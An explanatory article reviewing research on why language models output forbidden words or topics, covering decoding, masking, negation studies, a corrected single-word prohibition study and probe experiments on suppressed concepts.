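# Training-time and inference-time control of prohibited text in language models

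## How language models produce forbidden text and where it can be stopped

In work on language models, a prohibition is a rule that some word, phrase, style or subject must not appear in the output. Research papers also call this a "negative constraint". For example, a company may forbid its chatbot to discuss competitors, or a writer may ask for a summary without bullet points. Models often break such rules, sometimes in cases that look trivial. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France, tells the model not to use the word "Paris", and gets "Paris" back.

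Developers and users can act against such failures during training, which sets the numbers inside the model, and during inference, when the finished model generates text.

### From tokens to text

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "So long and thanks for", "all" is likely and "of" is not. Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is usually one token, while the German *Trägheit* takes three. This matters for bans because a forbidden word may span several tokens that are harmless individually.

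Generation runs in a loop. The network reads the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A decoding program then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program can divide the logits by a setting called temperature before the softmax, and a higher temperature makes the draw more random. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

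No step in this loop checks the text against a rule. A prohibition in the prompt is just more input to the network, and it works only to the extent that it changes the logits.

The logits depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the weights after each prediction to make the actual next token more probable. In post-training, they train the network on instructions with good responses, then use preference training to raise the probability of a chosen output relative to a rejected one. They often then train it further on problems with checkable answers. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes the context and the activity inside the network but not the weights.

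### An instruction shifts the odds, a mask removes the option

The learned prior is the probability a trained model assigns to a continuation before anyone adds a prohibition. It reflects every stage of training, so a habit may come from post-training as well as from web text.

In a toy example from *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the text so far is "The dog chased", and the vocabulary holds only "cat", "ball" and "car", with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Suppose "cat" is forbidden and, for illustration, that an instruction in the prompt lowers its logit by 1.5 and leaves the other two unchanged. With token masking, the decoding program instead sets the probability of chosen tokens to zero at each step of generation.

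| | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prohibition (the learned prior) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Instruction lowers the logit of "cat" by 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Mask on "cat" | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Because of the instruction, "cat" is no longer the most likely next word. Greedy decoding would now avoid it every time, but sampling would still produce it in three runs out of ten. The same model can therefore appear to follow or break the same instruction, depending on the decoder.

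The effect of a push also depends on the prior. If the logit of "cat" had started at 5.0, its prior would have been 97%, and the same push of 1.5 would have lowered it only to 90%. The mask reduces the probability to zero in both cases, but only for that one token. "Kitten" and "Cat" are different tokens, and guaranteeing anything about a whole text requires additional methods. The mask also leaves the odds between "ball" and "car" unchanged, even if neither suits the sentence.

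### What people forbid

The toy example bans an exact word, which is the easiest kind of prohibition to state and check, but someone still has to decide what counts as a violation. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play the party game Taboo, where a player describes a word without using certain related words. They counted both the forbidden word and any word with the same root as violations.

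A ban on a style habit covers a pattern that can appear anywhere in the text. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) used such rules, including bans on bullet points, markdown headers and first person. A program can detect violations by matching strings, but these rules are harder to follow because a text offers many opportunities to break them. If a habit has a 1% chance of appearing at each of 100 independent points in a text, the chance that it appears at least once is 63%.

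String matching is not enough to enforce a ban on a subject, because a model can discuss the subject without naming it. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, describe a chatbot for applicants to British universities that must not bring up American ones. A reply that praises Stanford breaks the rule even if it never contains the words "American universities". They therefore had GPT-4 judge whether each reply mentioned the subject directly or indirectly, and humans checked a sample.

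The last kind concerns knowledge that the model has but should not reveal. Jurafsky and Martin quote a rule against providing information that could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It comes from the system prompt of Claude Opus 4, the instructions that its developer, Anthropic, places before every conversation. Businesses also have information they want models to withhold, and the benchmark in *DUET* (2026) includes requests for private personal data, the names and parameters of a system's internal tools, and the thresholds a company uses in risk control. Some of the requests are paraphrased, encoded or disguised as ordinary business tasks. An output fails if it lets the reader recover the secret, however it is worded.

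### Four explanations of failure

Researchers have offered four explanations for why a model writes what the prompt forbids. They predict different observations, but more than one can be true of the same model.

One account is that the learned prior is too strong, as in the toy case where a push of 1.5 left "cat" at 90%. If so, violations should become more frequent as the prior rises, and in failed cases the instruction should have lowered the forbidden word's probability, but not by enough. Rana found the first pattern in one model, where violations rose from 5% to 44% of samples as semantic pressure increased. Semantic pressure is his term for the forbidden word's learned prior at the point where the answer begins.

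*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) took questions that eight models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models gave the same answer again in 37% to 71% of cases, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, both recent commercial models. The six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. In both negated questions and prohibitions, a negative word in the prompt appears to compete with a continuation that training made probable, though the two tasks are not quite the same.

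Priming is a rise in the probability of forbidden text caused by naming it in the prohibition. Evidence for it would be a model producing the text more often when the same request includes the ban. Castricato and colleagues tested this on conversations designed to lead towards a forbidden subject. OpenHermes-7B, a small open model, mentioned the subject in 33% of replies without the ban and 36% with it, while GPT-4's rate fell from 33% to 13%. The net effect of the ban was therefore at most a slight increase in mentions by the weaker model and a large decrease by the stronger one.

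Averages can hide priming in particular prompts. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) report that the forbidden concept rebounds immediately after the negative instruction, and more strongly when long or related text follows. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared how easily a concept could be read from a model's internal state. The concept was easiest to recover when the prompt simply mentioned it, harder when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and far harder when the prompt left it out. Forbidding a concept by name therefore leaves it active inside the model, but usually less active than simply mentioning it does.

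That ordering is also evidence against the third account, on which the model misunderstands the negation and treats "do not say X" much like "say X". If this fully explained the failure, adding "not" should barely change the probabilities, or should change them at random. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six families of open models on pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and its negated version. On the negated prompts, the right answer got a higher logit than the wrong one between 45% and 58% of the time, which is about chance. However, adding "not" moved the gap between the two logits in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs.

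Sensitivity is a lenient measure because even the smallest shift in the right direction counts. Zhou and colleagues also found where the signal is lost. In the later layers, attention modules, which carry information from one position in the text to another, promoted the familiar association. When the researchers cut these late modules off from most of the text, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral.

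The two studies of negation disagree about how models process it. Zhou and colleagues think the model mostly builds a representation of "not an amphibian" and works from that. Yoon and colleagues describe a process that weakens the original answer and promotes a stock alternative, such as "Paris" for any capital. When the stock alternative is the original answer, the model is especially likely to repeat it. In both accounts, when the model gives the forbidden answer anyway, it has registered the "not" but something else has outweighed it, which again points to the prior.

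The remaining explanation is that a rule given at the start of a conversation may lose influence as the context grows. Evidence for this would be a model that follows a rule early, breaks it later on a comparable request, and follows it again after somebody restates it. Gamage ran scripted debugging conversations with 12 models, adding roughly 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions to some of the conversations. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16. Over the same turns, it always included an incident number that the same set of rules required. Restating the rules in time restored compliance. The amount of text seems to matter more than the number of turns, which had no measurable effect of its own. The decline also varied by model, and Gemma 4 31B showed almost none.

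Gamage's design does not rule out one possible explanation for the contrast between the ban and the requirement. The required incident number appears in every earlier reply, so the model has more and more examples to copy, whereas replies that obey the ban contain nothing comparable to copy.

Models can also break an instruction that they still remember. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models that developed an idea over several turns could restate their brief with 97.3% accuracy, even though some of them were breaking it at the time. Adherence does not always decline steeply. *SEQUOR* (2026) reports that accuracy in following a single rule given in the first turn falls by at most 12% over 50 turns.

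### Where to intervene

Reviews of the field sort methods by the stage at which they act. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, separates training from inference and, within inference, prompts from changes to internal activity and changes to decoding. With routing added, the points of intervention run from the outermost to the deepest as follows:

1. In the prompt, the user or operator states the rule, rewords it or repeats it.
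2. During decoding, a program changes the token probabilities, as token masking does, or lets text run until a banned pattern appears and then returns to its first token and chooses again, which is backtracking.
3. In the activations, steering adds a vector to the model's internal activity during generation to weaken or strengthen a concept.
4. Through routing, a system decides at run time which model, prompt or processing path handles a request.
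5. In the training objective, developers change what fine-tuning rewards, for instance by making the version without the forbidden text the chosen one in preference training.
6. In the training data and the weights, developers filter out the unwanted material before training, or apply unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer holds or produces given content.

The first four don't change the model's weights, so an operator can change the rule from one request to the next. Training is less flexible. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes that training-based control needs labelled data and extra computation, and that what the model learns is specific to that model.

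Where to stop forbidden text depends on why the model produces it. If naming the forbidden word primes the model to produce it, a ban that avoids the name may be enough. If the rule's effect fades as the text gets longer, the rule can be restated in a few tokens. Neither helps much when the word has a prior probability of 97%, but a mask that blocks its tokens would work immediately. A mask is of little use for a forbidden subject or a secret, because nobody can list all the tokens that might reveal it.

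### Why a violation rate needs company

The usual measure of success is the violation rate, the share of outputs that contain prohibited text. It is easy to compute, but a model can reach a rate of zero by returning empty outputs. Any sensible comparison of interventions therefore also measures collateral damage, the loss of quality, diversity or ability that an intervention causes.

The right metrics depend on the task. For a business assistant, the obvious danger is refusing legitimate questions, and the *DUET* benchmark scores this over-refusal as well as violations. In Taboo, a description has to let someone guess the word, so Candussio and colleagues had people and other models guess the words from the descriptions. Ranking the methods by guessability gave a different order, and a different top method, than ranking them by violation rate.

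Obvious checks can miss some of the damage these controls cause. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a method that makes a small model attend more strongly to its system prompt, which told it to answer only in French. In the smallest model tested, the share of long outputs fully in French rose from 31% to 94%. But in a somewhat larger model, forced to keep writing to a fixed length, the share of outputs whose second half was about the instruction itself rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. A language detector would have missed this problem and recorded a success. Jurafsky and Martin also cite evidence that filtering toxic material out of the training data makes models somewhat less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity.

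A violation rate also needs a baseline. Castricato and colleagues measured a rate of 36% for OpenHermes-7B with a ban and 33% without one, so the ban achieved nothing. If the baseline had been 90%, a rate of 36% would have been a large improvement. Reply length matters too, because an intervention that halves it also removes about half of the places where a forbidden habit could have appeared.

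## One forbidden word: how the learned prior predicts failure

If prohibitions fail because of a strong learned prior, measuring the prior should help predict which ones will fail. Rana tested this on a very simple case, a single forbidden word in a one-word answer. He published the work in January 2026 and a corrected version in November 2026. In both versions, he links failure to the prior. In the first, he also concluded that most failures happen because the prohibition names the forbidden word, but the correction overturned that conclusion.

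### Measuring the prior of one word

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights that Alibaba released in 2024. Rana collected 2,500 prompts that each have a natural one-word completion, which became the forbidden word. Some are idioms ("Don't count your chickens before they ___"), some are facts from the database Wikidata ("The chemical symbol for gold is ___"), and some draw on everyday knowledge ("You use scissors to ___ paper"). GPT-5.2 wrote the everyday prompts and another, more open-ended set that supplied completions of low and medium probability.

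He then measured the forbidden word's probability at the start of the answer, with and without a prohibition in the prompt. P0, the semantic pressure, is the probability without the prohibition. P1 is the probability when the prompt also contains a sentence such as "Do not use the word 'book' in your answer." The suppression is P0 − P1, so if a word's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.20, the suppression is 0.70. A negative value means the prohibition made the word more likely.

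For both measurements, Rana added up the probabilities of the word's variants, which differed in capitalization and in whether they had a leading space or trailing punctuation.

To count violations, he had the model answer each prompt 16 times with the prohibition in place, which gave 40,000 answers. He used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a top-p filter of 0.9, which keeps the most probable tokens until they cover 90% of the probability and discards the rest. A token with a probability above 0.9 is therefore always chosen, and a discarded token never is, so a prompt's violation rate follows P1 closely but not exactly.

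### From the prior to a violation rate

Rana fitted a logistic curve to the 40,000 answers:

probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For P0 = 0.1, the sum in the brackets is −2.67 and the predicted violation rate is 6.5%. For P0 = 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the rate is 38.6%.

| P0 | Sum in the brackets | Predicted violation rate | Observed violation rate |
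|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.95 | 5.0% | |
| 0.1 | −2.67 | 6.5% | 5% (low pressure) |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | 38.6% | 44% (high pressure) |
| 1 | −0.19 | 45.3% | |

Each observed rate is an average over a bin of prompts, so it need not match the curve at a particular point. In the first version's table, each bin was 0.2 wide, and 2,109 of the 2,500 prompts fell in the lowest or highest bin. If most of those prompts have a P0 close to 0 or 1, the observed rates for these two bins should be compared with the ends of the curve, 5.0% and 45.3%, which they match closely.

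The middle of the curve is less certain. The three middle bins held only 391 prompts in the first version, and all three had violation rates between 20% and 21%. That looks more like a plateau than a steady climb, though with so few prompts it could be chance.

For this model, the odds of a violation are about 16 times higher at P0 = 1 than at P0 = 0. The trend held when Rana repeatedly resampled the prompts at random and refitted the curve, with 95% of the slopes between 2.53 and 3.01. But even for a word the model would otherwise almost certainly have written, the curve predicts that the prohibition works more often than it fails.

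The curve closely fits the average violation rates of the bins, with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit. It is weaker at predicting single prompts, for which the corresponding measure, a pseudo-R², is only 0.165. A pseudo-R² of 0 would mean that the curve does no better than predicting the overall violation rate every time. The first version described the relationship as tight and said it explained 78% of the variance.

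The two numbers are compatible because averaging hides the differences between prompts. A bin with a violation rate of 44% could contain prompts that each fail 44% of the time, or a mix of prompts that always fail and prompts that never do. The curve would fit the average equally well in both cases.

A low pseudo-R² is also partly unavoidable for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose half of the prompts had a true violation rate of 5% and half had a rate of 44%, and a forecaster knew which were which. The forecaster would still score only about 0.21 by McFadden's definition, the most common one, because knowing a prompt's violation rate isn't enough to know whether a given response will violate the rule. A score of 0.165 is therefore not evidence that the curve is wrong, though something other than P0 may also separate the prompts that fail from those that don't.

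### Equal priors, unequal suppression

Rana compared failures and successes within the same pressure bin. The prohibition lowered the word's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes (95% interval 0.61 to 0.65). In failures at low pressure, the prohibition raised the word's probability.

Some of this gap follows from how he formed the groups. He counted a case as a failure if the forbidden word appeared, which is more likely when P1 is high. P0 hardly varies within a bin, so a high P1 is almost the same thing as weak suppression. Failures were therefore bound to show weaker suppression, so the gap can't establish that weak suppression is a separate cause.

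The size of the gap still suggests that the prohibition suppresses the word on some prompts and barely affects others with a similar P0. Imagine 100 prompts, each with a P0 of 0.95. If the prohibition reduced each to 0.44, sampling would produce both failures and successes, but the suppression would be the same in both groups and the gap would be zero. If it removed the word completely in 56 prompts and did nothing in the other 44, the gap would be about 0.9. The observed gap of 0.63 is closer to the second case.

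Words with similar P0 can still have very different priors, though. Words with a P0 of 0.9 and 0.999 both fall in the top bin, but the same drop in logit reduces the probability of the 0.999 word less, as in the toy example with "cat". If a prohibition lowers both logits by 5, the first word's probability falls to 0.06 and the second's only to 0.87. The model would probably violate the prohibition in the second case, which would appear in the data as weak suppression.

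In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide for researchers who study the inside of language models, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, and they prefer to measure differences between logits. If the log-odds of the forbidden word predicted violations better than P0 does, the learned prior would explain more of the failures than the corrected paper suggests.

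### The last six layers

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each contains an attention module and a feed-forward network, which processes every position in the text separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each of these parts adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. At any point, this vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier parts. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the logits.

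Rana used three techniques that rely on this structure. One is the logit lens, which applies the final matrix to the residual stream of an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, in which the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer 20 vector at the word "Tower". When Rana applied the lens to the forbidden words, failures and successes separated in layers 22 to 27.

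The separation could have started earlier in a form the lens cannot detect. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21, whereas a lens with additional training does. To test whether the earlier layers already hold the forbidden concept, researchers train small classifiers called probes on the model's internal states.

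The second technique is direct logit attribution. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can multiply one module's output by the final matrix to find how much that module adds to the forbidden word's logit. In the late layers, the feed-forward networks added more to that logit in failures than in successes, and attention subtracted less.

The first version reported the opposite result for attention. At layer 27, attention's average contribution was −0.132 in failures and −0.048 in successes, so it opposed the word more when the model failed. The feed-forward contributions were +0.386 in failures and +0.097 in successes. A likely reason is that the first version pooled prompts of all pressures. Most failures came from high-pressure prompts, where both the promotion of the word and the resistance to it may be larger. If so, the first version's figures partly reflect the prior itself.

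Direct logit attribution can mislead because later modules can erase what an earlier one has written. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in a small four-layer model. Attention modules consist of several heads that work in parallel, and six heads in a later layer removed about 91% of what one early head had written. Under attribution, the early head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top" in a sentence about a cupboard. The result stayed the same when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the sentence. This problem matters less for Rana's result, because few later modules could erase the output of layers 22 to 27. Janiak and colleagues still recommend checking attributions by changing the computation and observing the effect.

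In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal state, and inserts it at the same layer while the model processes a second prompt. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, inserting a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower while the model processes a prompt about the Colosseum changes the predicted city from Rome to Paris. For prohibitions, the two prompts are the same question with and without the ban.

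Copying a state from the run with the ban into the run without it tests whether that state is sufficient to suppress the word. Copying in the other direction tests whether suppression needed the state that the patch replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can give different results. For instance, when two parts must work together, disabling either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. In the corrected version, Rana reports that the late layers carry the prohibition's effect in both directions.

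That finding is weaker evidence about where suppression originates than it may seem. A late residual stream already contains the results of all the earlier layers, so a patch there transfers those results too. A patch after the last layer has to transfer the whole effect because no layers remain to change it. The earliest layer at which a patch begins to work is more informative, because it shows when the effect of the ban reaches the position where the model chooses its answer.

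The same reasoning casts doubt on the first version's patching results. That version used 769 prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8 and copied states from the run without the ban into the run with it. Copying states at the end of the network should have restored the word's original probability, an average rise of at least 0.3 for these prompts. The largest rise Rana reported in the last four layers was 0.07.

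In most of the earlier layers, the patches lowered the word's probability, by up to 0.22. He took this as a sign that the copied states supported suppression, but they came from a run with no prohibition, so they contained nothing to support it. A simpler explanation is that a state from another prompt disrupted the computation, which would make any particular word less likely.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for reviewing such experiments. The checklist includes reproducing some of the patches and checking that the measure suits the hypothesis, with logit difference as an example of a better measure than raw probability.

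### How often naming the word backfires

The first version classed 441 of 504 failures (87.5%) as priming and the other 63 as "override", in which the prohibition lowered the word's probability but the feed-forward networks raised it again.

A failure counted as priming if the prohibition had raised the forbidden word's probability or if the model put more attention weight on that word in the prohibition than on the negation. Attention weights describe how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. In the idiom "By the ___", for example, the weight was 0.30 on the forbidden word "book" and 0.11 on the negation, and the model answered "book".

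In its example of an override, the currency of Brazil, the paper gave a suppression of 0.92 and a final probability of 0.82. If both figures measure the same probability, it must have started at 1.74, which is impossible.

The classification as a whole failed because Rana had looked for the attention pattern only in failures. When he measured it in successes too, he found it in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. If one prompt in five ends in failure, roughly the share in the first version, a prompt that shows the pattern still has about a 20% chance of failure. The pattern's frequency in successes is not surprising, since a model has to use the forbidden word in the prohibition to work out what to avoid.

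The condition based on probability does help predict failure. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. On the same assumption, learning that it rose would increase the estimated chance of failure from 20% to about 34%. Part of this difference is again automatic, because a word that becomes more likely will appear more often, whatever caused the increase.

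The corrected version divides failures by how the prohibition changed the forbidden word's probability. The prohibition raised it in 27% of failures, lowered it too little in 40% and barely changed it in 33%. By this measure, suppression was weak or absent in nearly three quarters of failures.

These figures are net effects, so some priming may not show up in them. Naming a word might raise its probability while "do not" lowers it by a similar amount, and the case would then count as barely changed. Some shifts could also be mistaken for priming, because adding any sentence to a prompt changes the probabilities a little. Comparing the prohibition with one that names a different word would help separate the effect of naming the word from the effect of adding a ban.

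Mentioning a word can make a language model more likely to produce it, even without a prohibition. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) placed a short text before a question and measured the probability of a word from that text as the answer. In one condition, the text was a single random word such as "Promotion", followed by a question about the colour of mangoes. In all five models they tested (GPT-2 XL and four Llama models), words in the added text became more likely, even when they had nothing to do with the question. The researchers call this effect contextual entrainment.

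The increase was often 10 to 100 times, but from starting probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001. Even a hundredfold increase would therefore raise a word's probability to about 0.1 at most, and usually far less. A word with a P0 of 0.9 has almost no room to rise. Priming should therefore matter most for words the model was already unlikely to write, which fits the finding that the prohibition raised the word's probability in failures at low pressure.

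The size of the priming effect also depends on the baseline. Mann and colleagues measured the rebound after "do not mention X" mainly against the word's probability much later in the same text. Rana compared the same question with and without the ban, which is more relevant to a user deciding whether to add one.

The correction also weakens the case for the first version's main advice, to avoid naming the forbidden word. Rana suggested alternatives such as "Do not mention any cities" instead of banning "Paris", but left testing them to later work. If priming had caused 87.5% of failures, such rewording could have prevented most of them. Rewording can still help where the ban raised the word's probability, and perhaps in some cases where the effects of naming and forbidding cancelled out.

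### Larger models and longer answers

All of Rana's results come from one small model, and other models may respond differently. Studies of contextual entrainment give some idea of how the priming part might differ between models. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models from seven families, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They measured how much more likely a model is to write a whole sentence when that sentence is in the prompt.

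In three base models, the average log-probability per token rose by 2.07, which makes each token about eight times as likely. In the instruction-tuned versions, it rose by 1.98. Instruction tuning therefore barely reduced this increase, although it did make the models' answers more accurate when a distracting sentence was present.

The effect generally shrinks as models grow, but slowly. For sentences that express an opinion, Liu and Chu found that the increase fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in one with about 50 times as many weights. For false statements about the subject of the question, the increase grew slightly with model size.

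*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports a similar split for single words in the Pythia family of open models. A related fact in the prompt raised the logit of its answer word by 4.78 in a model with 410 million weights and by 3.69 in one with 12 billion. For irrelevant or random words, the increase was greater in larger models. A forbidden word is usually related to the question, so a ban may prime larger models less. But none of these experiments included a prohibition, so they do not show whether larger models suppress a high-prior word more reliably.

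The one-word format also limits how far the results generalize. For many of the questions, the forbidden word is the only correct answer. If a prompt asks for the chemical symbol for gold and forbids "Au", the model can obey only by giving a wrong or evasive answer. In ordinary writing, a model can usually use a synonym or rephrase the sentence, which should make a ban easier to follow. But the word could appear at many points in a long text, and P0 measures its probability only at the first.

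## What stays inside the model when a concept is suppressed

Rana found that naming a forbidden word raised its probability in only 27% of failures, but a concept can also shape a text that never names it. A model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives may obey and still write about chopping. Several research groups have therefore looked inside models to see whether a ban removes a concept or only keeps its name out of the text.

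Many researchers compare the problem to a psychology experiment. In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they failed. The participants kept ringing the bell, and when later invited to think about the bear, they thought about it more than people who had received that invitation from the start. The usual explanation, as summarized by Mann and colleagues, is that a person has to bring a thought to mind to check whether it is absent, and that distraction makes suppression harder still.

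The analogy could mean two things for language models. The weaker claim is that a concept is more active inside the model when the prompt forbids it than when the prompt never mentions it. The stronger claim is that it is more active than when the prompt mentions it without forbidding it. Only the stronger claim would mean that forbidding a concept backfires, because any prompt containing the words "white bear" gives the network something about bears to process, whether or not it forbids the topic.

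### Reading a concept with a probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal state whether a concept is present. The state is a vector h, and the probe computes

f(h) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the same function that Rana used for his curve. To train a probe, researchers run the model on some texts that contain the concept and some that don't, save the states, and adjust w and b until the scores separate the two groups. The model's own weights stay the same. If w · h + b comes to 2, the score is 0.88, and if it comes to −2, the score is 0.12.

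Ramnauth and Scassellati, in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained such probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B for 17 categories of concept, including weapons, self-harm and privacy. Each category had on average 24 texts with the concept and 34 without it. Ten of the 34 were near misses, such as "The arctic predator searched near the shoreline" for the concept of a white bear. The probes classified 78% to 83% of new texts correctly, while always answering "absent" would have scored about 59%.

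The researchers then wrote five versions of each of 136 prompts. For the white bear, the basic prompt was "Describe an arctic environment." The other versions added one of these sentences:

- "Include white bear in the description." (mention)
- "Do not mention white bear." (direct ban)
- "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." (indirect ban)
- "Do not mention flowers." (unrelated ban)

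They repeated part of the experiment on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, using the indirect ban. The average probe scores were:

| Model | Concept absent | Indirect ban | Mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

With the direct ban, the scores after Llama's last layer, measured at the tokens tied to the concept, were 0.26 when the concept was absent, 0.85 when it was forbidden and 0.87 when it was mentioned. These results support the weaker claim, but Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that the results do not consistently support the stronger one.

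On average, the model gave the forbidden words a slightly smaller share of its attention when they were banned (about 0.010) than when they were only mentioned (0.012). This contradicted the first hypothesis, that a ban would increase attention to them. Some heads in the middle layers did attend to them more under a ban, by up to 0.068.

A comparison of the direct ban with the unrelated one tested whether any ban would have the same effect, but it used only seven pairs of prompts. The average difference was indistinguishable from zero. The individual heads highlighted in the paper had p-values between 0.004 and 0.016, but about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads would fall below 0.01 by chance.

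### The word is already in the prompt

The main objection to the probe results is that naming a concept in the prompt makes it decodable whether or not it affects the output. The direct-ban scores for Llama support this. Before the first layer, when the state contains only the tokens' initial vectors, the concept already scored 0.80 in both the forbidden and the mentioned versions, against 0.22 when it was absent. The network had not yet processed the words "do not". The gap between forbidden and absent was 0.58 before the first layer and 0.59 after the last, so most of what the probe detected may have been the word.

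The last token of the prompt is a better place to measure, because the model predicts the next word from there. At that position, the score under a direct ban peaked at 0.67 in layer 3, compared with 0.37 for a mention, and then declined in deeper layers. The wording of the prompts could explain this peak, even though it looks like the stronger white bear effect. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" ends with other words, so an early layer has a shorter distance to carry the concept under the ban.

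The indirect ban addresses part of the objection. It never names the bear, yet in all three models the concept scored far higher than it did when absent, so the probe must detect more than the exact word. But "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" still describes a polar bear, and a model that can interpret the description will represent one. The experiment lacks a control prompt with an instruction to *include* a large white mammal living in arctic regions. Without that control, we can't tell whether the lower score under the indirect ban comes from the prohibition or from the vaguer wording.

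Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a comparable control on Anthropic's Claude models. They asked a model to copy an unrelated sentence, such as "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and varied the part of the prompt about another concept, such as citrus fruits. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. They counted how often the concept ranked first among these words while the model was copying.

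The concept was almost never at the top when the prompt left it out. In two of the three kinds of task, simply mentioning the concept put it at the top in most trials, and adding "do not think about" left the rate about the same. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task brought the rate well below that of a simple mention. Naming a concept seems to activate it, and forbidding it does little to undo that, at least by this measure.

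The measure is lenient because the concept has to top the list at only one token in one layer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) measured the average strength of a concept over the whole copied sentence. When the prompt told Claude Opus 4.1 not to think about aquariums, only a slight trace of the concept remained. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same experiment on 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion weights. In those models, the forbidden concept stayed near the baseline for unrelated words, though often slightly above it. Both studies measured the concept at tokens of the copied sentence, which doesn't contain the forbidden word. That probably explains why their traces were so much weaker than the probe scores of 0.85.

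### Whether the trace changes the text

A concept can be present inside the model without affecting the output. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tested 40 concepts. The forbidden concept appeared among the lens's top five words in nearly every trial, yet the model copied the sentence perfectly each time. Lindsey found that in newer Claude models, even a concept the prompt asks the model to think about fades to baseline by the final layer, whereas in the older Claude 3 models it was still detectable there.

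Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of whether an internal state influences a model's answer or is like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude answered "rugby". Such states can therefore drive an answer that depends on them, but the experiment doesn't show that a forbidden concept alters a text about something else.

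Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for that kind of influence, called semantic leakage, by measuring how close each output was in meaning to the forbidden concept. Under the direct ban, similarity was 0.012 higher than when the prompt didn't mention the concept (95% interval 0.003 to 0.021). Asking the model to include the concept raised similarity by 0.120. The researchers describe, for example, models that avoided the term "self-harm" but wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care.

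Even the small rise of 0.012 may not be specific to the forbidden concept, because outputs were closer to the concept after the unrelated ban (0.299) than after the ban on the concept itself (0.284). Any prohibition may change the text slightly.

The comparison is also uneven, which could hide some leakage. The researchers excluded outputs that broke the ban, but they kept outputs that named the concept in the other conditions. These made up 10% of outputs from the basic prompt and 12% of those from the unrelated ban, and they probably raised the averages for both comparison groups.

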